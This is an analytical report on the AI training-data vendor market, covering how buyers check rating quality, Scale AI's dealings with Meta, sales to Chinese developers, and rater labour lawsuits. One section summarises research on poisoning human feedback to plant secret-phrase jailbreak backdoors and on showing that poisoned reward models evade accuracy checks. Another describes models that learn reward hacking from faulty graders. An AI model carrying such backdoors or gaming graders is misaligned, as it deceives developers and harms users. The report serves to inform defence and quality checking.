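Casilli (2025) concludes in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* that Scale recruited highly educated raters as "window dressing" for investors, including Meta. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, since large developers commonly buy from several vendors at once. If TechCrunch's report is right, however, Meta's researchers turned away from Scale over quality, and only after Meta had paid $14.3 billion for a stake in it. Meta may have cared less about the data than about hiring Wang, but it could afford to inspect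 what it was buying.

### How fast clients can leave, and who pays

Two of Reuters' sources said the structure of data-labelling contracts let Google leave quickly. Several raters told Business Insider that their dashboards were empty or nearly empty after projects for Meta's competitors stopped, and one lost access to multiple projects overnight, according to VnExpress' *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*.

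Leaving may be harder for clients that buy training environments. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that switching is too costly because vendors build up expertise over years of repeat orders. A developer trains on an environment, finds what its model still can't do and orders more material to fill the gap. By one industry count, four American companies hold more than 75% of this market. Dagher wants the government to treat training data as a strategic asset, and the case for that is stronger if vendors are hard to replace. Both accounts can be right, because Google had spent a year lining up alternatives, whereas a developer that relied on one vendor for most of its environments could not move in a week.

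Replacing Scale quickly also creates a problem for the next vendor. Handshake's chief executive told Reuters that demand "tripled overnight" after Meta's deal. Meeting that demand meant finding and screening many experts quickly, roughly as Scale had to when it was trying to meet Google's demands. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Handshake screened carelessly. But a spammer removed from Outlier could apply to another platform, and a client in a rush to replace Scale would have little time to ask how that platform checks degrees.

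Scale's business did suffer in 2025. It had expected $2 billion in revenue that year, according to the Israeli news site Mako, but told Forbes that it took in just under $1 billion. That was more than the $870 million it earned in 2024. In July 2025 it laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. In a memo, Droege blamed shifts in demand, rapid hiring, too many layers and confusion about the data team's mission. Mako's account of the memo doesn't mention screening.

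Outsiders have trouble establishing which clients left Scale. In November 2025 its chief financial officer, Dennis Cinelli, told CNBC that the company was "still in business with all our customers" (*Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky*, 2025). But OpenAI had publicly confirmed it was leaving, and Scale's website listed neither OpenAI nor Google nor xAI as a customer. Cinelli also said the data business had grown every month since the deal, which could be true even if it had first shrunk sharply. Scale says on its home page, *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions*, that it serves 90% of the world's leading makers of generative AI, but Meta is the only large chatbot developer it names there.

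Scale has since focused more on building AI applications for companies and governments. According to Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs*, it cut dozens of jobs in December 2026 from the team that serves AI developers, even though Forbes expected its total revenue to pass $1 billion that year.

The harm fell largely on people who had not designed the screening. Raters who had done honest work for Google lost that work along with the spammers, while Scale's investors gained from Meta's investment and its founder got a senior job at Meta.

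### Vendors that serve competing developers

Jonathan Siddharth, chief executive of the vendor Turing, told Reuters that developers were coming to see neutrality as essential. He apparently meant that no developer should own a vendor its competitors use. But a vendor that works for two developers can still carry knowledge from one to the other, even if no developer owns it.

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a November 2026 investigation, explains how this happens. A developer that wants its model to make better slides might buy an imitation of PowerPoint with a rubric for grading the results. The first version may have bugs or a rubric that rewards the wrong thing, and the developer wastes expensive computing time finding out. Once the vendor has fixed the faults, it can sell the product to a second developer at almost no extra cost.

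A developer can pay up to four or five times the ordinary price for exclusivity, but the vendor's staff still remember which mistakes to avoid when they build something similar for a competitor. Surge's website promotes this experience as a benefit, advertising environments from "the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

Reuse can improve quality because later buyers benefit from the first buyer's testing. Chinese developers reportedly buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they assume those products work. But that assumption is only as reliable as the first buyer's checks. Google's growing orders, for example, would have made Scale look like a safe choice.

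In August 2026 Forbes reported that American vendors, including Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, work for large Chinese technology companies as well as American ones. The Bosnian edition's summary, *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, names Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the clients. Some of the contracts cover ready-made datasets. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American vendors.

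That figure is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests. Two entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). It covers data labelling in general, and nobody has published a separate figure for training environments. ChinaTalk named nine vendors, including Turing, but its evidence varied by company and doesn't establish that all nine sold environments. Its evidence on Mercor is more specific, because it obtained data indicating that Mercor sold Alibaba environments for software engineering.

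Chinese clients provided about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but about half of AfterQuery's, according to Forbes. Mercor could therefore drop them much more easily than AfterQuery if an American client insisted.

The American client would first have to know about the vendor's other clients, and some vendors told Forbes that they don't disclose who their clients are. Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale was reported around the world, but a vendor can sell a dataset to a client's competitor without announcing it. Developers that left Scale to protect their plans may have moved to vendors whose other clients they can't identify.

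Dagher finds that virtually no American laws govern these sales. The Justice Department restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but its rule doesn't cover data unrelated to individuals, which is much of what vendors sell. Dagher proposes banning direct sales to listed Chinese developers. For all other sales, a vendor would have to establish who owns the customer and what the data will train, and would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs. Dagher argues that such a rule would be enforceable even though data is easy to copy, because vendors have only a handful of well-known customers.

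Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a free-market advocacy group, has also called for restrictions and closer scrutiny of vendors that work for the US government. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) describes the group's example, Surge, which has worked for the US Army and Air Force and reportedly supplies Tencent. The Pentagon designated Tencent a Chinese military company in 2025, a label Tencent disputes. The group objects to the same company serving both sides, but doesn't claim that Surge passed on classified information.

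These proposals aim to protect America's lead in AI, and a vendor could comply with all of them while still using lessons from Anthropic's projects in OpenAI's. A developer that wants to prevent this has to negotiate its own protection. Publicity alone has not made vendors more selective. Mercor still raised money three months after Forbes' report, and it now plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese developers as clients, according to two people cited in Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

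## Experiments on bad ratings, and what a buyer's checks can catch

Buyers and vendors usually look for poor work in four ways. They slip questions with known answers into a rater's queue, compare raters with each other, review a sample of the work, and use software or their own judgment to spot text written by a chatbot. Experiments and audits since 2022 show roughly how much each check misses.

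### Gold tasks

A gold task has a known answer but looks like any other task. If a rater picks the answer that calls ibuprofen harmless for someone on warfarin, the vendor learns that the rater was careless or didn't know the answer was wrong.

According to Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a good gold task has an answer that is certain and resembles the ordinary tasks around it. In an experiment with 90 raters, they compared realistic gold tasks with cruder ones that told the rater which option to select. A rater's results on the realistic tasks better predicted the quality of the rest of their work.

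Gold tasks need questions whose answers are certain. Such questions tend to be easy, so gold tasks test raters' attention more than their ability to settle a hard question about drug interactions. If the gold answers are based on a bad guideline, raters also score well by following it.

Raters can also adapt their effort to the checks. Liu and colleagues model a rater who earns a bonus for passing and can choose how hard to work. With more gold tasks, the rater can more safely aim just above the pass mark. The uncertainty in the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold tasks. Going from 25 gold tasks to 100 reduces it by a factor of only about 2.4. If raters didn't adapt, it would shrink exponentially. Liu and colleagues still recommend a few tens to a hundred gold tasks, because raters can learn to game a small set.

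### How often honest raters agree

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, gave them a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that these raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

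The screening may still have worked. OpenAI had selected people who were good at spotting harmful answers and sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and people who notice more may disagree more. But a buyer who looked only at agreement would have chosen the unscreened group.

Agreement also varies with the task. In *HREF* (2024), raters with university degrees and near-perfect approval records agreed 67% of the time on average, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 task types. A vendor could raise its agreement rate just by taking on easier work.

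If every question had a right answer and raters made their mistakes independently, 75% agreement would mean each rater was right about 85% of the time. But raters also agree when they make the same mistake, and many questions have no single right answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that attributes disagreement to ambiguous wording and differing values as well as to error.

These causes are hard to separate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of wrong labels at 1.4% and 3.6% in two public preference datasets, but at 39% and 48% in two others. A dataset with 48% of its labels wrong would be barely better than coin tosses. The high estimates probably include many labels on which reasonable people differ.

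Removing unreliable raters can also change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A vendor might consider such exclusions routine data cleaning and never mention them to the developer.

### Second reviews, and questions written to defeat the model

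Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit. It is a test, not training data, but outsiders can inspect it, unlike most of what vendors sell.

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used outside experts and an AI agent to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and that the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

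The exam's makers then ran their own check, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% when a single reviewer's objection was enough to flag a question. A vendor that had promised no more than 20% wrong science answers could therefore have kept or broken its promise depending on who counted and how.

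The makers probably raised the error rate by selecting questions that the best models got wrong, since a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers. If models fail 10% of the 950 sound questions and all 50 of the faulty ones, the finished test has 95 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, and the error rate has risen from 5% to 34%. If better models fail only 5% of the sound questions, just over half of the finished test is faulty.

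Developers buy many training problems on the same principle, so the share of faulty ones will tend to rise as models improve unless the problems are reviewed more carefully.

A similar pattern has turned up in coding. OpenAI audited 138 problems from the SWE-bench Verified test that one of its models had not consistently solved. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

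### When the rater asks a chatbot

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave a summarising task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They used keystroke records and a text classifier to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used AI. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure at about 30% and found that asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that figure roughly in half.

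Those summaries were high-quality but resembled one another. Workers asked not to use AI left out more of the essential keywords, so a vendor that keeps chatbots out may deliver work that looks worse. Both studies are three years old and covered a task that suits chatbots, so they provide little evidence about how many doctors or lawyers on expert platforms use chatbots.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, usually because of the style, and only five of the 44 had used detection software. Researchers with more than five years' experience had noticed such answers more often, which suggests that the others were missing some.

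A preference rating gives a detector even less information, because it is only a choice between A and B. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 raters and more than 7,000 labels on subjective questions. Raters who saw an AI's suggestions largely adopted them, and felt more confident but worked no faster. AI models scored higher when tested with the resulting labels.

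Copied work is hard to catch with other checks. Raters who consult the same chatbot tend to agree with each other, which raises the agreement rate, and the model may also appear to improve.

Banning raters from using AI altogether could still be a mistake. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the construction of a large preference dataset, reports agreement rates on objective tasks of 87% for people with AI tools, 81% for people alone and 75% for AI alone. A developer may reasonably want raters to look things up with AI, as long as the raters check its answers and the developer knows they are using it.

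### Faulty graders in training environments

Like a flawed rubric, a flawed automatic grader affects every attempt it marks. Vendors rarely publish the environments they sell. The best account of bought environments in early 2026 comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research institute Epoch AI. The interviewees' main worry about quality was reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task. One founder said guarding against it took "many many iterations". A researcher at an AI lab complained that many imitation websites were too buggy to be useful.

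Tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each, and one company estimated that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing to train on a single task. A faulty task can therefore waste more on computing than it cost to buy.

*How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, who has worked on training Gemini, describes what models learn from such faults. In one example, a simulated customer database returns old information, so a sales agent that follows the right procedure loses marks and learns to avoid that procedure. In another, a support agent earns marks for closing tickets and learns to close them without solving the customer's problem. Auriel W's rule of thumb is to stop and repair any environment that fails in more than 5% of runs.

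Audits of public coding and agent tasks, which have the same basic design, provide firmer numbers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test released by Scale AI, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked AI models to write wrong fixes that would still pass the tests. *Veritas* (2026) examined several graders for AI agent tasks.

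| Audit | What it checked | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 731 coding tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% broken |
| Rajan | 49 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 22% accepted a wrong fix; 58% when a stronger model wrote the fixes |
| *Veritas* | 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam | 33% accepted wrong work or rejected correct work |
| *Veritas* | 106 coding tasks in DeepSWE | 34% gave full marks to an incomplete fix |
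| *Veritas* | 500 tasks in MCP-Atlas, graded by an AI model | 14% got different verdicts on identical input |

The result of a check depends on the checker as well as the product. Rajan's rate more than doubled with a stronger model. At OpenAI, an automated review found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, while engineers found them in 34.1%.

Rajan also checked 873 solutions that had been used to train a public coding model. The model's developers had kept them because they passed the tests, but 6.9% were wrong. One wrong solution dropped security checks from a login service. Another matched the random numbers in the test to answers in a prepared table.

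Researchers disagree about how much faulty graders harm a model. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) reviews the evidence. In theory, a grader that makes random errors still teaches the right behaviour, provided that it passes correct work more often than incorrect work. Systematic leniency is worse. In one experiment, researchers made half of the graders too lenient, and the model's true ability fell by 7 points. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of ordinary errors and measured losses when 20–30% of the labels were wrong. But Rajan cites an experiment in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.2 points. A buyer who finds a faulty grader has good reason to reject it, but hasn't yet shown that it harmed the model.

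Environments are cheap to check. Rajan spent about $87 on AI fees to run the checks on the benchmark and two training sets. Repairing them is harder. When an AI model wrote new tests to block wrong fixes, 61.9% of those tests also rejected the correct fix. Automatic repair can work with better safeguards. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a system that combined several kinds of check cut the share of tasks that passed inspection despite being impossible from 12.4% to 2.3%.

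### Deliberately corrupted feedback

Someone who chooses which ratings to corrupt can do more damage than a careless rater. Rando and Tramèr showed this in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) by training a model that behaved normally until a prompt contained a secret phrase, and then gave harmful answers. They had to corrupt about 5% of the ratings for this behaviour to persist in the finished model, though a smaller share was enough to compromise the reward model.

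Later work suggested that detection is harder. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), researchers corrupted between 1% and 5% of the data to make a model speak well or badly of a chosen subject. The corrupted reward models were about as accurate as clean ones on ordinary ratings, so a developer who tested only for accuracy would not have noticed the corruption.

The attacker could also be inside the vendor's systems. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which an intruder controlled the platform that collected the ratings and reversed those on one subject. The model gave bad answers on that subject and satisfactory ones elsewhere. This could happen at a real vendor even if every rater worked honestly.

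All of these were experiments, and some used models far smaller than today's. *RLHFPoison* (2023) tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters and assumed that the attacker could see the whole dataset, which a vendor can do but a single rater normally can't. The paper calls defence a challenging research problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) offers a partial remedy, a training method that treats corrupted ratings as rare outliers and gives them less influence. The method is less suited to a large, consistent set of false ratings, which may not look like outliers.

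### Looking for 5% in a batch

Suppose a developer buys 10,000 preference ratings, and someone has reversed 500 of them. Honest raters agree 75% of the time on this kind of task. A reviewer who rechecks an honest rating will therefore agree with it 75% of the time, but will agree with a reversed one only 25% of the time. For the whole batch, the agreement rate is:

(0.95 × 75%) + (0.05 × 25%) = 72.5%

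If the developer rechecks 200 ratings, it should expect 55 disagreements from the corrupted batch and 50 from an honest one. Chance typically moves the count by about 6 in either direction, so 55 would look normal. An alarm set at roughly 60 disagreements would go off for only 5% of honest batches, but it would catch the corrupted batch about one time in five.

The developer would need about 1,900 rechecks to catch it 80% of the time with the same rate of false alarms. At five minutes each, the rechecks would take one reviewer four weeks of full-time work.

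Even this assumes that the developer knows the honest rate is 75%. The two groups of InstructGPT raters differed by almost five points, nearly twice the drop that the developer is trying to detect. If the developer's baseline is off by that much, extra rechecks won't help. Raters' standards can also change during a long project, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

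Gold tasks can greatly reduce the number of checks a buyer needs. If honest raters get 95% of them right, the corrupted batch will get 90.5% right, and about 180 gold tasks will detect the difference as reliably as 1,900 ordinary rechecks. This works only if the saboteur reverses gold tasks as often as other tasks, and a saboteur who can recognise them will answer them correctly.

Statistics on each rater help more if a few people are responsible. Suppose five of 100 raters reverse every answer. The developer rechecks 20 ratings from each rater, or 2,000 in total. It should agree with an honest rater on about 15 and with a saboteur on about 5. If it investigates everyone with 9 or fewer agreements, it will catch each saboteur almost 99% of the time and wrongly suspect about one honest rater in 250. This tells the developer which raters to question, for roughly the effort needed to learn that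 something is wrong with the batch.

Raters who choose at random are harder to find this way, because the reviewer will agree with about 10 of their 20 ratings. The same rule would catch only about 41% of them. It would work better to give each rater ten gold tasks and investigate anyone who got seven or fewer right. The developer would then catch about 95% of the random raters and wrongly suspect about 1% of the honest ones.

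If all 100 raters reverse five answers each, no single rater stands out. If the batch contains 1,000 ratings on medicines and all 500 reversed ratings are among them, overall agreement is still 72.5%, but agreement on medicines is only 50%. Rechecking 50 of the ratings on medicines would probably reveal the problem, if someone checked that subject separately.

### At delivery and six months later

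The developer has the best chance to act on poor ratings when the data arrives. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that the developer can probably do little to fix them later in training.

At delivery, the developer can run each environment's grader on a correct solution and several wrong ones. It can also enforce a minimum score on gold tasks, preferably ones it wrote and kept hidden from the vendor. It can enforce a minimum agreement rate too, if it pays for enough rechecks and the contract specifies the type of task and how agreement is counted.

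The delivered data can't prove that a rater took the required time or worked without a chatbot, just as it couldn't verify the degrees of Scale's Bulba experts. If the acceptance clause covers only the delivered files, the buyer won't get the vendor's records.

Suppose the dangerous warfarin answer appears six months after the model's release. The developer can't tell from the finished model which rater was at fault, as Liu and colleagues also point out, but it could retrain the model without one vendor's ratings and see whether the answer changed. Retraining would be expensive, and the answer might stay the same because a second vendor's ratings contained the same mistake.

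A cheaper way is to find the stored ratings on warfarin questions, ask pharmacists to recheck them and compare the vendors' error rates. This requires the developer to have a record of each rating's vendor, rater and guideline version. The comparison could show which vendor supplied wrong ratings and whether its raters were following the developer's instructions, but it would be weaker evidence that those ratings caused the answer.

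A faulty environment is easier to trace. If the developer has kept the program and the model's attempts, it can run them again, much as Rajan did with solutions already used to train a public model. It can then show exactly which wrong behaviour the grader rewarded. But the vendor may not know whether the developer used the environment as intended. Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used the company's environments for practice or to generate examples for the model to copy, and the founder said this would be "pretty hard to answer".

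## Who employs the raters: Kenya's courts and the American lawsuits

What raters are paid and whether they can refuse disturbing material depend on their employer, and a developer can't tell either from a finished rating. Many vendors say their raters are independent contractors and so have no employer. Developers say that if anyone employs the raters, it is the vendor. Workers in Kenya and the United States are challenging both claims in court.

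The dispute also bears on quality, because close supervision of raters can count as evidence that the developer employs them.

### OpenAI and Sama

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000, with Sama, a San Francisco vendor that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector, which it built into ChatGPT to filter out such text. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on the project for TIME using internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers.

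OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The most junior workers, who made up the majority of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44, and those who checked their work could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

| | OpenAI's account | Sama's account | Workers' accounts to Perrigo |
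|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | It set no productivity targets | 70 passages per nine-hour shift | 150–250 passages per shift |
| Pay | Sama's responsibility | $1.46–$3.74 an hour after tax | At least $1.32 an hour after tax for junior staff |
| Counselling | Sama's responsibility; OpenAI understood that one-to-one sessions were available | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time | Sessions were rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions |

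The disagreement about workload matters for the labels as well as the workers. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, and an ordinary reader takes about four minutes to read 1,000 words. With no breaks, a worker had just over two minutes per passage at 250 passages a shift, or nearly eight at Sama's figure of 70.

OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content. It did not say in the statement whether it had checked. OpenAI was more closely involved in the labeling. One worker, unsure whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence, asked OpenAI's researchers, but the document that records the question contains no reply.

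In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot, collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said that the original agreement did not mention illegal content and that OpenAI added such categories in later instructions. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had neither wanted that material nor opened the files. Sama dismissed the staff who had accepted the request without proper review. Requiring formal approval of new instructions could have stopped the request before staff acted on it.

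Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early, citing the images. But four employees said managers had told them the cause was a TIME investigation of Sama's work for Facebook, published that month. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content, while others lost their jobs.

### Can a vendor's workers sue a foreign client?

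Kenya's courts have come closest to answering who employs the raters, in two cases about Facebook's content moderators, whom Sama employed in Nairobi to remove violent and hateful posts. Like raters, moderators work for a vendor and apply a client's rules to one item after another, though they don't train chatbots.

Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022 over poor conditions and irregular pay, and said Sama had fired him for trying to form a union. In March 2023 about 185 other moderators sued over their dismissals. They said Majorel, the vendor that took over the work, had refused to consider them for jobs. Meta argued that it had no operations in Kenya and did not employ the moderators directly, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*.

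The labour court rejected that objection twice, in Motaung's case in February 2023 and in the larger group's in April. In March Justice Mathews Nderi issued temporary orders that halted the dismissals and let the moderators serve court papers on Meta at its American offices, according to NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*. The orders covered 260 moderators and barred Meta from moving their work to another contractor, according to Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, a summary of an essay in the magazine Rest of World.

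In June 2023 another labour court judge, Byram Ongaya, went further in an interim ruling. He reasoned that Meta was the principal employer because it set the operating requirements and performance standards, provided the digital workspace and paid the moderators through Sama, which acted as its agent. Almost any developer that buys ratings sets performance standards, so this reasoning could apply well beyond Facebook.

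Meta appealed, arguing that Kenya's constitution does not apply outside the country and that the labour court therefore had no power over a foreign company. In September 2024 three Court of Appeal judges ruled that both cases could proceed. They found that the labour court had acted properly when it intervened over the threatened dismissals. But they did not uphold its order suspending the dismissals and keeping the moderators on salary until the case ended, so the moderators had to wait for the outcome without pay.

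The appeal judges decided that Meta could face trial in Kenya. They did not decide whether it employed anyone there, and by late 2026 the labour court had not decided this either. In February the labour court postponed a ruling in the two cases, which delayed the trial, according to Capital News' *Kenya* (2026). In April the court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to appear for cross-examination about an affidavit she had filed for the company. allAfrica's *Kenya* presented this procedural order as a victory for the moderators.

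The larger case was back before the court on October 19, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). The moderators are seeking $1.6 billion, and their claims now include human trafficking, union-busting and the intentional infliction of mental harm. Another 30 former moderators have sued separately for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

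A client can leave a vendor much faster than a court can rule. Meta moved the moderation work to West Africa. The Associated Press reports in *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) that Sama stopped moderating for Meta but kept labelling AI data for it, until Meta ended a major contract in April 2026 and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs. In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) complains that Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. Losses on Sama's scale help explain that complaint.

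### Employee or independent contractor

Sama's workers were at least Sama's employees. Many American raters are officially in business for themselves, which means that they have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks. In California a company that treats a worker this way has to pass the "ABC test". It must prove that:

- the worker is free from its control, both in the contract and in practice;
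- the work falls outside its usual business;
- the worker already runs an independent business of the same kind.

If the company fails to meet any one of these conditions, the worker is an employee. A vendor like Scale AI will struggle with the second condition in particular, because its business is producing training data and its raters do that work.

Steve McKinney, a California rater on Scale's Outlier platform, sued the company in December 2024, saying it had promised $25 an hour and paid a fraction of that. According to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by the law firm King & Siegel, he also alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of raters' computers, cut their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. The Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying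 its workers* (2025) adds his claim that Scale removed raters from its Slack channels when they questioned their pay.

Scale denied breaking the law but agreed to a $12.5 million settlement for people who worked for it in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Lawyers may take up to about $4.2 million of that. A judge gave preliminary approval and held the final hearing on October 30, 2026, but had not ruled by November 17, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). King & Siegel, which represents workers in such disputes, thinks Scale settled because the ABC test is so hard to pass, which is plausible. The settlement sets no precedent, and Scale can keep calling its raters contractors.

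Dominique Cavalier made similar claims against Surge AI in May 2025. Cavalier described unpaid training and nearly impossible time limits, with lower pay for anyone who missed them.

In the largest of these claims, filed in federal court in Texas in May 2026, the plaintiff, White, accused Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). White says Mercor sets raters' pay rates, controls their hours, monitors their screens with a program called Insightful, and deducted hours before paying them. Contractors had already brought three class actions against Mercor over its use of contractors, Futurism reported, separate from the later suits over its data breach.

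California's test doesn't apply in Texas. Under federal wage law, workers are employees if they depend economically on the company, and contractors if they actually run their own business. Courts weigh the company's control alongside factors such as the worker's skill, investment and chance of making a profit, and no single factor is decisive. A cardiologist with a private practice who rates answers on Sundays would have a weaker claim to be an employee than someone who relies on Mercor's projects for a living.

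The court may never apply that test to Mercor's raters. Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to individual arbitration, where a private arbitrator would hear only White's claim. The judge issued an order on November 12, but its text was not public four days later. If Mercor wins this point, each rater may have to bring a separate case, and not many will do that over a few hundred dollars.

The U.S. Labor Department dropped an investigation of Scale in May 2025, on the same day that another former worker sued the company, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*.

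Scale's raters have also brought a claim similar to the Kenyan ones. In January 2025 a group of them said that training AI for Meta and Google had exposed them to material about suicide and violence against children, and that they never received the counselling they had been promised. Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to 'Depraved' Content* reports Scale's reply that such projects are critical to AI safety and that it does not take on projects that may include child sexual abuse material.

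The Kenyan moderators sued the client, while the American raters have mostly sued the vendor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not defendants in White's case, although all three are Mercor's clients.

### When the developer is an employer too

American law allows a worker to have two employers at once. Under a 2020 rule of the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union rights, a client is a joint employer if it has substantial, direct control over matters such as pay, hours, dismissal or supervision. A joint employer may have to bargain with the workers' union. The board adopted a broader rule in 2023, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect.

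Under the 2020 rule, telling a vendor's workers how to do a task counts as supervision, but telling them what to do does not. If Google orders 10,000 ratings of medical answers by Friday, it is saying what it wants done. If a Google employee goes through one rater's answers and explains how to judge them differently, that looks like supervision. Rating guidelines are harder to classify. Google could call them a description of the product it is buying, while a union could call them detailed instructions on how to think through each task.

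Google has twice disputed whether it employs its vendors' workers. In 2023, about 40 people in Texas who worked on YouTube Music through the vendor Cognizant voted for a union. The labour board found that Google was their joint employer and in January 2024 ordered it to bargain. Google appealed, its contract with Cognizant ended, and a year later an appeals court threw out the order because there was no longer anything to bargain about. Again, the client had left before the courts decided who the employer was. The second dispute, over Accenture's writers and analysts, was still in court in 2026.

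### Does the risk keep developers away?

Developers intervene in raters' work, which they would not do if they feared this risk above all. Google reportedly told GlobalLogic in December 2024 to stop raters from skipping prompts outside their expertise, eleven months after the labour board had ordered Google to bargain with the YouTube Music workers. The AI lab behind the project that Bianet described cut the time allowed for each task. OpenAI dealt directly with the InstructGPT raters.

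The risk seems to have more effect on how developers handle pay and welfare. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had stopped requiring its American suppliers to pay staff at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance. Google said the change made clear that it was not those workers' employer. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers dealt with Sama's questions about labels but left pay and counselling to Sama. Meta, by contrast, says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained counsellors on site.

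These are only a few cases, and the companies may have had other motives, such as avoiding the cost of managing counselling in Nairobi. Still, the cases suggest that fear of becoming an employer is a weak excuse for failing to check the quality of ratings. A developer can approve guidelines, plant its own gold tasks and ask for records of time spent without deciding anyone's wages. It takes a larger legal risk if it orders the vendor to fire a rater it finds unreliable. Asking the vendor to investigate is safer, though the vendor may do nothing.

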